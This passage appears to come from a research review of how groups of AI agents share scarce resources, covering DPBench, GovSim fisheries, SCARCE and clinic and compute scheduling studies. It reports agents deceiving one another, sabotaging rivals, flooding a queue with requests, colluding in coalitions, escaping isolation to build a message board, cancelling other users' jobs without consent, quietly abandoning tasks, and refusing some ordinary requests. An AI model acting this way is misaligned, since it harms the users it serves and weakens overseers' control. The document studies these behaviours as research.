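Small changes in how information is presented can also alter how agents respond to one another. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents moved round a circle after reading the others' positions. GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms. In one setting, Claude agents did the reverse. Predicting another agent therefore requires knowing how the situation is described to it, as well as which model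 it runs on.

### Language models at the table

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had five copies of a language model play the dining philosophers. At each of up to 30 time steps, all five chose simultaneously whether to take the left fork, take the right fork, release what they held or wait. The prompt included an instruction to avoid deadlock. In the basic version, the agents couldn't exchange messages. The five models tested all came out in 2025.

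| Agents | Runs | Runs with deadlock | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 11–47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 34–74% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59–88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 74–97% |
| Random legal actions | 30 | 13.3% | 5–30% |

Every model deadlocked more often than a program that acted at random, though for GPT-5.2 the difference could be chance. Random agents have an advantage because they rarely all make the same move at once. But they waste many moves, so GPT-5.2 and Claude ate about 50% more meals than the random program. DPBench also counts deadlocks strictly, recording one as soon as every fork is taken and nobody holds two, even if an agent might have released its fork on the next step. It counts a run as deadlocked, too, if it reaches the time limit before everyone has eaten enough.

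When the agents took turns within each step, GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama never deadlocked. Claude deadlocked in 60% of runs and Grok in 25%, mainly because they chose to wait so often that the runs timed out.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several changes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most.

| Change | Runs | Runs with deadlock | Meals per time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
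| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% | 0.53 |
| Instruction to predict the neighbours | 20 | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait sometimes | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| Ordering rule | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 30 | 10% | 1.11 |

One round of messages made no clear difference. Identical agents can announce the same plan, read that everyone else has the same plan, and all change it in the same way. With three rounds, they apparently had time to settle on different roles, but this took about four to five times as many calls to the model. Without messages, letting the agents remember the last three or five steps didn't help.

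Under the ordering rule, even-numbered agents reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered agents reach for the left. Some neighbours then compete for the same first fork, and the loser waits without holding either fork, which leaves the one on its other side free for someone else. This rule produced the most meals of any five-agent version, but they went to few agents. It scored 0.41 on DPBench's fairness scale, where 1 means equal meals and two agents splitting all the meals would score 0.40. With three rounds of messages, the score was 0.69.

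Deadlock fell from 90% to 5% when agents were told to predict what their neighbours would do. However, the same instruction suggested part of the answer, because it included advice to consider waiting if everyone was likely to reach for a fork at once. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the drop came from anticipation and how much from the hint.

Larger groups deadlocked less because a deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork at the same moment, so a single agent holding two forks or none prevents it. With ten agents, Llama's deadlock rate also fell, from 76.7% to 16.7%, and the random program's fell to zero. More agents usually make congestion worse, so these results don't mean that large groups share other resources better.

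These samples are small, so even after 20 runs without a deadlock, the true deadlock rate could be as high as 16%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that whether agents coordinate depends on the procedure around them, not on the model's ability. Changing the procedure did make a large difference for one model, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini differed so much under the same procedure that the model must matter too.

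### Nine jobs and two servers

The training data of most language models includes the dining philosophers puzzle. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studied a more ordinary problem with newer models. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish before a deadline and could send it to server A or server B. Server A had failed and then recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as down.

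In the main test, nine jobs remained with one round to go. A could process six jobs and B two. All nine agents read the same accurate record that A had just completed a request, and none could see the others' choices or send a message. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of completed jobs is

C = min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

The servers pick at random when they have too many requests. If all nine agents choose A, C is 6 + 0 = 6 and B is idle. This is not an equilibrium, because any one agent could raise its chance of success from two in three to certainty by moving to B. If seven choose A and two choose B, C is 6 + 2 = 8, the most possible. Each agent at A then has a six in seven chance of success, and moving to B would cut that to two in three, so this split is an equilibrium.

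Identical agents can't assign themselves the seven-two split unless something distinguishes them, but each can choose at random. If each picks A with probability 7/9, they complete about 7.4 jobs on average. They fill both servers only about half the time, and otherwise too many choose the same server. The best probability, about 0.74, barely improves the average.

None of the five models reached that average after reading the record. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88 jobs. In a separate test, Haiku still sent every request to A when told in the prompt that nine agents were competing.

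Ezaki and colleagues then added a number between 0 and 1 to each prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed across 24 groups per condition.

| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
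| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The two conditions with numbers used the same prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped. Sol sent almost the same overall share of requests to A in both. It seems to have treated a high number as a reason to choose B. In an earlier test with different numbers, it never chose B when its number was below 0.7, and chose B two thirds of the time when it was higher. When every agent in a group had the same high number, most of them chose B, and the group completed only two to four jobs.

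This is a practical version of the dining philosophers result. Giving every agent the same information can't lead them to different choices, even if that information is random, but giving each agent a different number can. The agents have to use their numbers, though, and Haiku and Luna mostly didn't. Opus wasn't part of this comparison, but in the earlier test of five models, it refused a third of the requests when it received a number.

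Haiku succeeded with an explicit rule that told agents with a number below 0.22 to choose B and all others to choose A. Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average, falling short of eight because the number of agents below 0.22 varied from group to group. An incomplete version, which told agents with low numbers to choose B and let the rest choose freely, had reduced Luna's average from 6.25 jobs to 5.25 because more than half of the rest also chose B. Luna did no better with the full rule.

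Completing all eight jobs every time requires a way to set how many agents go to each server. A correlated signal could do this by privately recommending A to seven agents and B to two. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinator that sees all the pending jobs and updates the remaining capacity after each assignment, but they didn't test one. Crowding isn't always harmful, though. Haiku still sent everything to A when only six jobs remained or when the agents had a second round, and it lost nothing.

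### Conformity outside the puzzles

Groups of agents with far more freedom also make the same choices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch of the code called "mvp-game-loop". When agents could write about anything, they repeatedly gave their first story the same title. When another group had to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

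Similar agents' tendency to make the same choice does little harm when they pick matching branch names, but it can exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. This is partly a social dilemma, since making more requests helps an agent only if the others don't do the same. Similarity makes it worse because all the agents discover the same trick at about the same time.

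Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. It proposes, as one remedy, a forum where agents agree on common practices, but its success depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents with conflicting goals sabotaged one another, which more variety alone wouldn't have prevented.

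### What each side can claim

The case for rules is stronger when similar agents must act at once and choose differently. An ordering rule takes one paragraph in a prompt, whereas three rounds of messages multiply the number of calls to the model. The operator only has to give each agent a different number and say what to do with it, without knowing what any job is worth. But the operator has to check that the model follows the rule, as the results for Luna show, and that the same agents don't always come last. Reassigning the numbers after each round would be one simple precaution.

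The gap between 7.46 jobs and eight is an argument for a central controller. Independent draws leave some capacity unused by chance, while a controller could assign exactly the right number of agents to each server. How much that gain matters depends on how often jobs compete for the last place before a deadline. The gain disappears when there is spare capacity or time for another attempt.

Supporters of negotiation can reply that most of these experiments removed the differences that bargaining relies on. The agents had the same model, the same instructions and nearly the same information. On the overnight cluster, Omar's checks can wait but Nadia's tests can't, so the agents already have a reason to act differently. Arthur's simulation and the groups of drivers show that a varied population can spread itself out without a rule. When Gemini's agents had three rounds to talk, they avoided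 deadlock in every run and shared the meals more evenly than under the ordering rule.

That reply is weaker when agents have to predict one another without messages. Many users choose the same few models, and their agents will read the same status pages, so two agents with equally urgent jobs would have little to tell them apart. Talking gives them a chance to create a difference, but only if they do what they say. In the three-round runs, Gemini's agents took the action they had announced 76% of the time, even though they shared a goal and had nothing to gain by misleading a neighbour.

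## Do agreements hold when the resource runs short?

An agent that shares a limited resource can often gain by breaking an agreement. Researchers have tested whether agents keep their agreements anyway, mostly in simulated fisheries and, in 2026, also with coding agents that bargain for a real machine.

### A lake with five fishers

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents fish the same lake. Each month has four steps:

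1. The lake starts with up to 100 tons of fish.
2. Each agent privately decides how much to catch, and all the catches happen at once.
3. Everyone learns what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good.

Because the fish double, the group can safely take half the stock. From a full lake that is 10 tons each, and over the 12 months of a run each agent would catch 120 tons. Taking slightly more ends badly. This is what happens if each agent tries to catch 12 tons a month:

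| Month | Fish at the start | Catch per agent | Fish left | Fish after regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent ends up with 32 tons. The group could have stopped the decline after the first month by cutting the catch to 8 tons each, which would have kept the stock at 80.

An agent still gains if it is the only one that overfishes. If one agent takes 20 tons from a full lake while the others take 10 each, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. The group can refill the lake by taking only 6 tons each the next month. The overfisher has gained 10 tons and given up 4, while each of the others has lost 4.

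Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the fishery and on two scenarios with the same mathematics: a sheep pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, but it sustained the resource for all 12 months in only 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, while most of the smaller models used everything up in the first month. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, a replication, reproduced most of these results, including the advantage of larger models. The models in the original study are all long out of date, so its survival rates are weak evidence about current agents, and its comparisons between conditions are more useful.

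When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion step for the four most successful models, overuse rose by about 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. Discussion helped partly because it let the agents work out what that catch was. Models that had to choose a catch on their own picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Adding one sentence to each agent's memory, which gave the sustainable limit and warned what would happen if everyone exceeded it, made the resource last four months longer on average.

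Agents can also restrain themselves without messages if they all work out the same limit. *Theory of Scene* tested two ways of reasoning in GovSim with the discussion removed. Agents that tried to predict one another collected 207 units in total, while agents that used the state of the resource to work out how the group should divide it collected 400. Similar agents have an advantage here, because in a fishery they all need to make the same choice.

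A newcomer isn't bound by an agreement that earlier users made. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and catches became much less equal. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, but the others then persuaded it to take less.

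### A reserve that nobody discusses

Newer models can still exhaust a resource when they can't talk to each other. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model each managed one household's electricity. Each household had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needed 10 kWh at night, so the four together were 11 kWh short. They could cover the gap by drawing on a shared reserve, switching off some appliances or buying from the grid. Each copy was told to keep its own household supplied and warned that heavy use could shrink the reserve's capacity for everyone, but it wasn't asked to protect the reserve.

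The reserve holds up to 60 kWh. In each round it regains

*r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*),

where *S* is the energy in it, *K* is its capacity and *r* is a fixed rate. Regrowth is fastest when the reserve is half full, which is how it starts, and slows down as the reserve empties. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied *r* so that the fastest possible regrowth was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round, against the constant demand of 11.

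GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all maintained the reserve when regrowth could match demand, but drained it when regrowth fell short. In the harshest setting, the reserve became practically empty in 29 of 30 runs, typically between rounds 14 and 20 of 24. Yet demand in that setting exceeded regrowth by only 1.83 kWh. Ignoring wear on the reserve, the households could have closed that gap by each giving up about half a kilowatt-hour a night.

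To check that the agents could have avoided this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what an imaginary social planner would do if it set one policy for all four households to maximise their combined benefit over time. The planner never let the reserve end a round below its most productive level. In a second calculation, selfish households also kept the reserve from ending a round below that level, as long as each valued the next round at 95% of the current one. If they valued it at 90%, they drained the reserve about as badly as Grok did and somewhat worse than the other two models did.

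Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion. The agents behaved as if later rounds mattered too little, although planning poorly or misunderstanding regrowth could have produced the same pattern. A higher reasoning setting greatly reduced the shortfall for Gemini but didn't help GPT or Grok. The planner also had an advantage, since its calculation assumed that the reserve would be needed forever, while the runs stopped after 24 rounds. The agents didn't know when the runs would end.

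The agents in the experiment exchanged no messages, so it shows only the problem an agreement would have to solve. An agreement to give up half a kilowatt-hour each would have been simple to state, and keeping it would have meant only a small loss for each agent.

### Laws that the agents write themselves

In the fishery, agents can talk, but nothing forces them to keep their agreements. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) added a way to make agreements binding. After each round of fishing and discussion, an agent may propose a law written as a short computer program. The law can cap catches, impose fines, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or expel a member. Before the vote, the system runs the law on a copy of the game and shows the voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the program runs every round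 from then on, so no agent can ignore it. This meets Ostrom's principle that the users of a resource should help make its rules.

Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings and leaves the game permanently when they run out. The table shows how often groups lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. The comparison groups could talk but couldn't pass laws.

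| Supply | Largest sustainable catch | Needed by five agents | Survived without laws | Survived with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | Falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | Falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

When the resource was abundant, the laws raised survival by 22.5 percentage points, or nine more runs out of 40. This result is suggestive, since it is statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.035) but not after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (*p* = 0.211). The advantage disappeared once supply became tight, even though the surplus from the early rounds would have just covered the later shortfall if the agents had saved it.

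In the harshest version, a full lake can feed only four agents. Without large savings, the group has to expel someone or let someone starve. Agents often proposed expulsions but rarely approved them. Across all three versions, laws that visibly removed a named agent made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of these laws passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits.

Negotiation on the overnight cluster looks easier because Omar and Rosa lose little by stepping aside. In Rehm's fishery, everyone needs the same amount and the loser is out permanently. Together, the cases suggest that agents can agree on how to share a scarce resource when their users' needs differ, but struggle when every possible allocation seriously harms someone who has to vote for it.

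Support for expulsion depended heavily on when the harm would occur. Rehm asked agents to vote on different versions of one expulsion law. When the preview showed who would be expelled immediately, 8% of votes were in favour. When the same removal would happen only in a later crisis, and the preview showed no victim, 55% were. Two thirds of the voters mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had not overlooked it. This is good evidence for settling the rules of a shortage before anyone knows who will lose. All seven groups that first expelled an agent within the first three rounds also survived, compared with one of the six that first did so in round 6 or later, although healthier groups may simply have acted earlier.

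Agents' willingness to be removed also depended on their prompts. In a severe shortage with no extra instruction, they voted for their own removal 34% of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about acting in their own interest cut it to 2.5%. If different users write the prompts, one user could protect their agent with a single sentence and leave agents with more generous instructions to be removed instead.

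Rehm tried three changes to the harshest version. Extended reasoning raised survival from 2.5% to 27.5%, but the group lost members in all eleven successful runs. A starting treasury of 100 units also raised survival to 27.5%, but ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members because they could share out the reserve instead of choosing a member to sacrifice. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised survival to 15%, which could be chance. This was a weak test of central control because the agent in charge enacted only about three laws per run, compared with more than ten in the groups with extended reasoning.

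### Electing a leader

A group could also elect a leader to propose a plan, without letting the leader control the others' catches. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a version of GovSim with 8 or 20 agents and up to six rounds. The fish multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3 each round, so no fixed catch was always safe. Four candidates each wrote a plan, the other agents voted, and the winner's plan went to everyone. Each agent still chose its own catch in private. After the harvest, only the leader saw the exact figures, and it reported on them to the group.

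Groups with elections lasted more than twice as long as groups without leaders and caught 55% more fish. They also lasted about a third longer than groups with one permanent leader. With eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, 63% of groups with elections lasted all six rounds, compared with 53% of groups with a permanent leader and none without a leader.

Results under permanent leaders varied widely around the average, depending on the leader's personality. Faulkner and colleagues gave each candidate a personality, from altruistic to competitive. In the same setting, groups with a permanent leader who cared about both the group and itself survived 90% of the time and caught more than groups with elections. Groups with a permanent competitive leader almost always collapsed in the first round. Elections mainly protected groups from keeping a bad leader, and voters usually chose candidates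 whose plans would preserve the stock.

The elections may not account for all of the improvement, however. All agents in the leaderless groups had neutral instructions, while many groups with elections included candidates instructed to put the group first. Those candidates also fished, and they often took very little. When most of the candidates were self-interested and allowed to deceive, GPT-4o groups lasted only 1.8 rounds on average, about the same as groups with no leader. Catches were also less equal with elections than under a permanent group-minded leader, partly because competitive candidates took large catches while altruistic ones took little.

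The leader's reports raise a further problem, because talk can support an agreement only if it is reasonably honest. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a different game, in which agents built up industry and armies while drawing on one shared environment. Agents could announce whether they planned to attack a neighbour. The announcements lowered the risk that everyone would die out but didn't reduce the fighting, and agents sometimes deceived one another even when they had not been given permission to lie. Agents depleted the environment less when they could see both how much of it remained and how well their neighbours' past announcements had matched their actions. The game also misled the agents by stating that green energy would restore the environment, when it could only slow the damage.

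### Five coding agents and one machine

In all these games, the agents' only job is to manage the resource. *SCARCE*, from October 2026, tests agents that have other work to do. Five coding agents each have to rebuild a different program, using only its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. They can run, compile or test anything only on a single shared machine, which one agent can use at a time. Each agent normally has 1,000 credits for bidding and 25 minutes per task. Waiting for the machine uses up those minutes, but negotiating doesn't. When everyone's time is up, the agents see their results, write a report on what went wrong and start another task, for up to four tasks in a row.

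Before each turn on the machine, the agents that want it go through four phases:

1. Each *declares* its bid for a position and a length of time.
2. Each *explains* to the others why it should have that position.
3. Any agent may *talk privately* with another, to ask for support or offer a trade.
4. Each *votes* by submitting a full schedule, and a program combines the votes into the final order.

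The prompt tells agents to decide mainly by price. But since the final order depends on their votes, they can agree to put a lower bidder first.

Agreements sometimes held when the resource ran short. In one round among agents built on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, one agent bid 300 credits and two others bid 250. One of the lower bidders said it needed 175 seconds and had less than 176 left. The highest bidder voted to let that agent go first because its own deadline was further away. The other lower bidder objected that it too would run out of time in any later position. The figures support this, since it had about 245 seconds left and would have needed 265 to wait and then finish. Only one of the two lower bidders could meet its deadline, whatever the agents agreed. The instructions told agents to keep their deadlines secret, so the others had no independent way to check such claims.

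### Favours, reputations and house rules

The researchers were looking for emergent institutions, their term for rules or commitments that agents devise for themselves and that last beyond the round in which they form. Three language models classified the negotiations, which came from more than 1,500 records of agents at work. The table shows the percentage of rounds in the first task with each behaviour. A round can count in several rows.

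| Behaviour | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading favours over time | 19 | 13 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Forming a coalition | 14 | 10 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Protecting a reputation | 30 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Making or citing a rule | 19 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Putting the shortest job first | 44 | 32 | 26 | 41 | 14 |

Agents running the larger recent models built relationships, while those running older and smaller models relied on familiar scheduling rules. Giving Luna more time to reason didn't change this. Agents that formed relationships also sent more private messages. In the first task, GLM-5.3's agents sent them in 62% of rounds, compared with 13% for Luna's.

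Some agents kept their promises even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. In one run, two agents tied at 350 credits for the front position, and one gave way to honor a deal they had made three rounds earlier. Another agent wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Groups also created their own mediating rules for ties. One agent proposed ranking equal bids by task number because everyone could apply that rule without further discussion, and another later cited it as the group's established practice.

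When agents could revise their bids during a negotiation, the share of cases in which they made or cited such rules rose from 33% in the first task to 73% in the third. When bids were fixed, the share fell from 48% to 37%. The researchers suspect that agents turned to existing rules to avoid constant rebidding.

Agents need memory to sustain agreements. With it, GLM-5.3's agents traded favours in 18% of rounds, formed coalitions in 27%, and showed coalition loyalty and concern for their reputation in 6% each. Without memory of earlier rounds, they did none of these things. They couldn't repay favours they didn't remember, but they also didn't offer favours or appeal to their reputations. This suggests that, as the theory of repeated games predicts, agents do so only when they can benefit later.

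Agents also sometimes favoured a coalition partner over a rival with a similar request. This happened in 6% of rounds with GLM-5.2, 3% with Kimi K3 and 2% with Opus 5. A standing arrangement to take turns going first can resemble bid rotation, a form of collusion between bidders. The smaller models formed no coalitions, so their users might regularly lose out in groups that included both smaller and larger models, though the experiment didn't test mixed groups.

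Agents have also made such arrangements outside experiments. The researchers point to an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. The agents invented commands such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files, and pressed one another to keep earlier commitments.

### From favours to bidding wars

The relationships between agents in *SCARCE* often weakened. As a run went on, agents traded fewer favours and bid more. In tests where agents couldn't change their bids during a negotiation, the median winning bid rose between the first and last quarters of a run from 350 to 625 credits for GLM-5.3, from 300 to 875 for Kimi K3 and from 750 to 1,000 for Luna.

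The experiment's design may have contributed to this. After every task, the agents reflected on their mistakes, and the instructions encouraged them to drop any strategy that hadn't led to a finished program. The tasks were so hard that no agent finished its first one. An agent that had cooperated would therefore have learned that cooperation failed, even if no other strategy would have worked either. Agents with achievable tasks might keep their arrangements longer.

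Unequal budgets also seem to raise bids. GLM-5.3's average bid fell between the first and last tasks when every agent had the same number of credits, but rose when one agent had 500 more than the others. Luna's bids rose even more sharply with unequal budgets.

Extra credits didn't always give the richer agent a lasting advantage. The table shows how often it won the front position in the rounds it entered, grouped by how much of its budget remained.

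| Budget left | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| More than two thirds | 45% | 84% |
| One third to two thirds | 25% | 33%, in only three rounds |
| Less than one third | 11% | 53% |
| All rounds | 34% | 73% |

GLM-5.3's richer agent spent heavily at first, then won less often than expected by chance. Luna's richer agent kept outbidding the others and rarely ran low on money. Unequal user budgets could therefore have mild or severe effects, depending on the model.

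The researchers also gave GLM-5.3's agents different deadlines, from 10 to 25 minutes.

| Task | Average bid with a near deadline | Average bid with more time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 46 |
| Second | 131 | 39 |
| Third | 70 | 225 |
| Fourth | 219 | 236 |

In the first two tasks, agents in a hurry bid more than the others, as they should if bids are to reflect urgency. In the third, they bid much less, and in the fourth the two groups bid almost the same. The researchers think that hurried agents learned to recognise when they had too little time left to finish and stopped competing. Some of the agents' written explanations support this. One agent wrote that it bid nothing because it could no longer use a turn.

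Stepping aside in that situation frees the machine for someone who can use it, but it makes bids harder to interpret. A low bid could mean that a job isn't urgent, or that it is so urgent that the agent has given up on finishing it in time. A scheduler that uses only prices would treat the two alike. The user might also have preferred a partial result to none, and might not have wanted the agent to decide whether to give up.

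### What *SCARCE* leaves open

*SCARCE* shows that agents can form commitments and keep some of them under pressure. The researchers say they haven't established whether doing so leaves the group better or worse off. Letting an agent with little time go first might rescue its work or waste machine time on a job that will fail anyway. Repaying a favour might support useful cooperation or delay a more valuable test.

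They also did not compare negotiation with a central scheduler. A fair comparison would give both methods the same agents, tasks and deadlines, then measure missed deadlines, progress on the programs and how evenly each method shared the machine's time. It would also need tasks that agents can finish, because if every agent is going to fail, how the machine is allocated can't make much difference to the number of completed programs.

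## How separate agents compare with one coordinator

Paliskara and colleagues compared negotiation with central control, which *SCARCE* didn't do. In each of 77 scenarios, including the overnight cluster, they gave the same requests to a coordinator, a peer-to-peer team and a *silent team*. Like a peer-to-peer team, a silent team has one agent per user, but its agents can't send messages.

The scenarios cover four settings. Each request was simple enough for one current agent to handle, so failures should mostly reflect poor coordination. The two right-hand columns each list the figure for Claude Opus 5 first, then the one for Claude Sonnet 5.

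| Setting | Scenarios | What the score measures | Coordinator | Peer-to-peer team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | 25 | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best plan | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Merge queue | 3 | Value of released code changes, compared with the best plan | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | 24 | Urgent patients booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |
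| Group orders | 25 | Orders that honour one user's special request | 88%, 75% | 44%, 37% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra also took part in every setting except the merge queue, and Qwen3.8-Max took part in the first and third settings. The coordinator did better than the teams in all four settings. But the teams failed for different reasons in each, and a remedy that worked in one setting sometimes had no effect in another.

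### A budget that nobody manages

Between 4 and 16 users share each compute budget. Teams that sent no messages achieved 7% of the best plan's value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Messages helped, but peer-to-peer teams still achieved less than half as much value as a coordinator.

Many of the agents never took any action. All the jobs start automatically, so an idle agent's jobs still use the shared tokens, often on work that won't finish. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents took at least one action. In teams of sixteen, 10% did, or one or two agents per team. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. In 96% of the runs with large GPT-5.6 Terra teams, no agent tried to change anything in the last third of the night. Larger teams scored lower, and Paliskara and colleagues found that the lower scores were associated with low participation, late starts and especially tokens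 used on unfinished jobs. However, the large and small teams had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole difference.

GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without those users' consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher, so an agent that seized the cluster may have been filling a role that nobody else had taken on.

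The researchers then gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in the other it could only advise. Both versions beat the leaderless team at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When they also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, the teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but the teams of sixteen didn't.

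An advisory lead didn't control the machine, but it could succeed because every user had told their agent to go along with its decisions. The comparison with the coordinator is a little unfair because every lead was told to spend tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, whereas the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone. The researchers also had to discard more than half of Sonnet 5's four-user runs with a lead because of errors at the model provider, so the evidence for Opus 5 is firmer.

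### Deciding what to leave out of a release

In the merge queue, four programmers each want a code change in the next release of a software library. Every change has to pass tests on one or two shared machines before the release closes. The hardest scenario has one machine and 105 minutes, but the four changes need 130 minutes of testing.

The priorities are fairly clear from the users' messages. One change fixes a security hole that the company will announce the next morning. Two customers need another change before they can launch on Monday. A third stops a fault that the build team has been cleaning up by hand every few days. The fourth corrects some documentation examples for a tutorial due later in the month, and the best plan drops it.

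For any two changes that a peer-to-peer team released, the more valuable one went first only 19 to 49% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order. Coordinators put the more valuable one first at least 97% of the time.

The table shows what happened in the hardest scenario when the researchers changed the team's instructions. Scores are percentages of the best plan's value.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
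|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79 | 79 |
| Peer-to-peer team | 65 | 55 |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Team whose agents know the release manager's priority order | 97 | 67 |
| The same, with an instruction that the last change drops out | 83 | 95 |
| Team with a lead, where everyone knows the order | 45 | 67 |
| The same, and the lead's first message drops the last change | 95 | 96 |

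Adding a lead had always helped with the compute budget, but here it made both models' teams perform worse. Opus 5's team did poorly even when the lead and all the agents knew the priority order. The lead became useful once it had to start by announcing which change would be dropped. Without a lead, Opus 5's agents did just as well when they knew the order, and Sonnet 5's did nearly as well when they also knew that the last change had to be dropped.

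The last four rows rest on only four or five runs each, so the differences among them may be partly due to chance. The coordinator also didn't have the priority order, so it is unclear how well it would have done with it. Still, the results favour a simple mediating rule. A release manager who knows the priorities can write them down in a sentence, so the agents don't need to negotiate over whose change matters most.

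### Urgent patients at a full clinic

The clinic has no open appointments. When an urgent patient calls, an agent has to move a routine appointment, give the urgent patient that slot, and find the displaced patient a new one. In a team, each caller has a separate agent, so each scenario has between 17 and 52 agents.

Each medical problem comes in two versions. In one scenario, a 77-year-old man takes the blood thinner warfarin, and his clinic requires a blood test on the day he starts any drug that interacts with it. In the *assembled* version, he calls and says a dentist has just prescribed such a drug. In the *scattered* version, he calls only to move next week's routine test. More than an hour later, his daughter calls a different agent about her own inhaler and mentions the dentist's prescription in passing. An agent has to connect the two calls to realise that he needs a test that day.

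| Model | Coordinator, assembled | Team, assembled | Coordinator, scattered | Team, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's team scored 36 points lower when the facts were scattered, while its coordinator scored only 4 points lower. When each caller supplied all the facts, three of the five teams scored within four points of their coordinators, but Opus 5's team still trailed by 12. Except for Opus 5, this is what we would expect if a coordinator's main advantage is that it hears everything.

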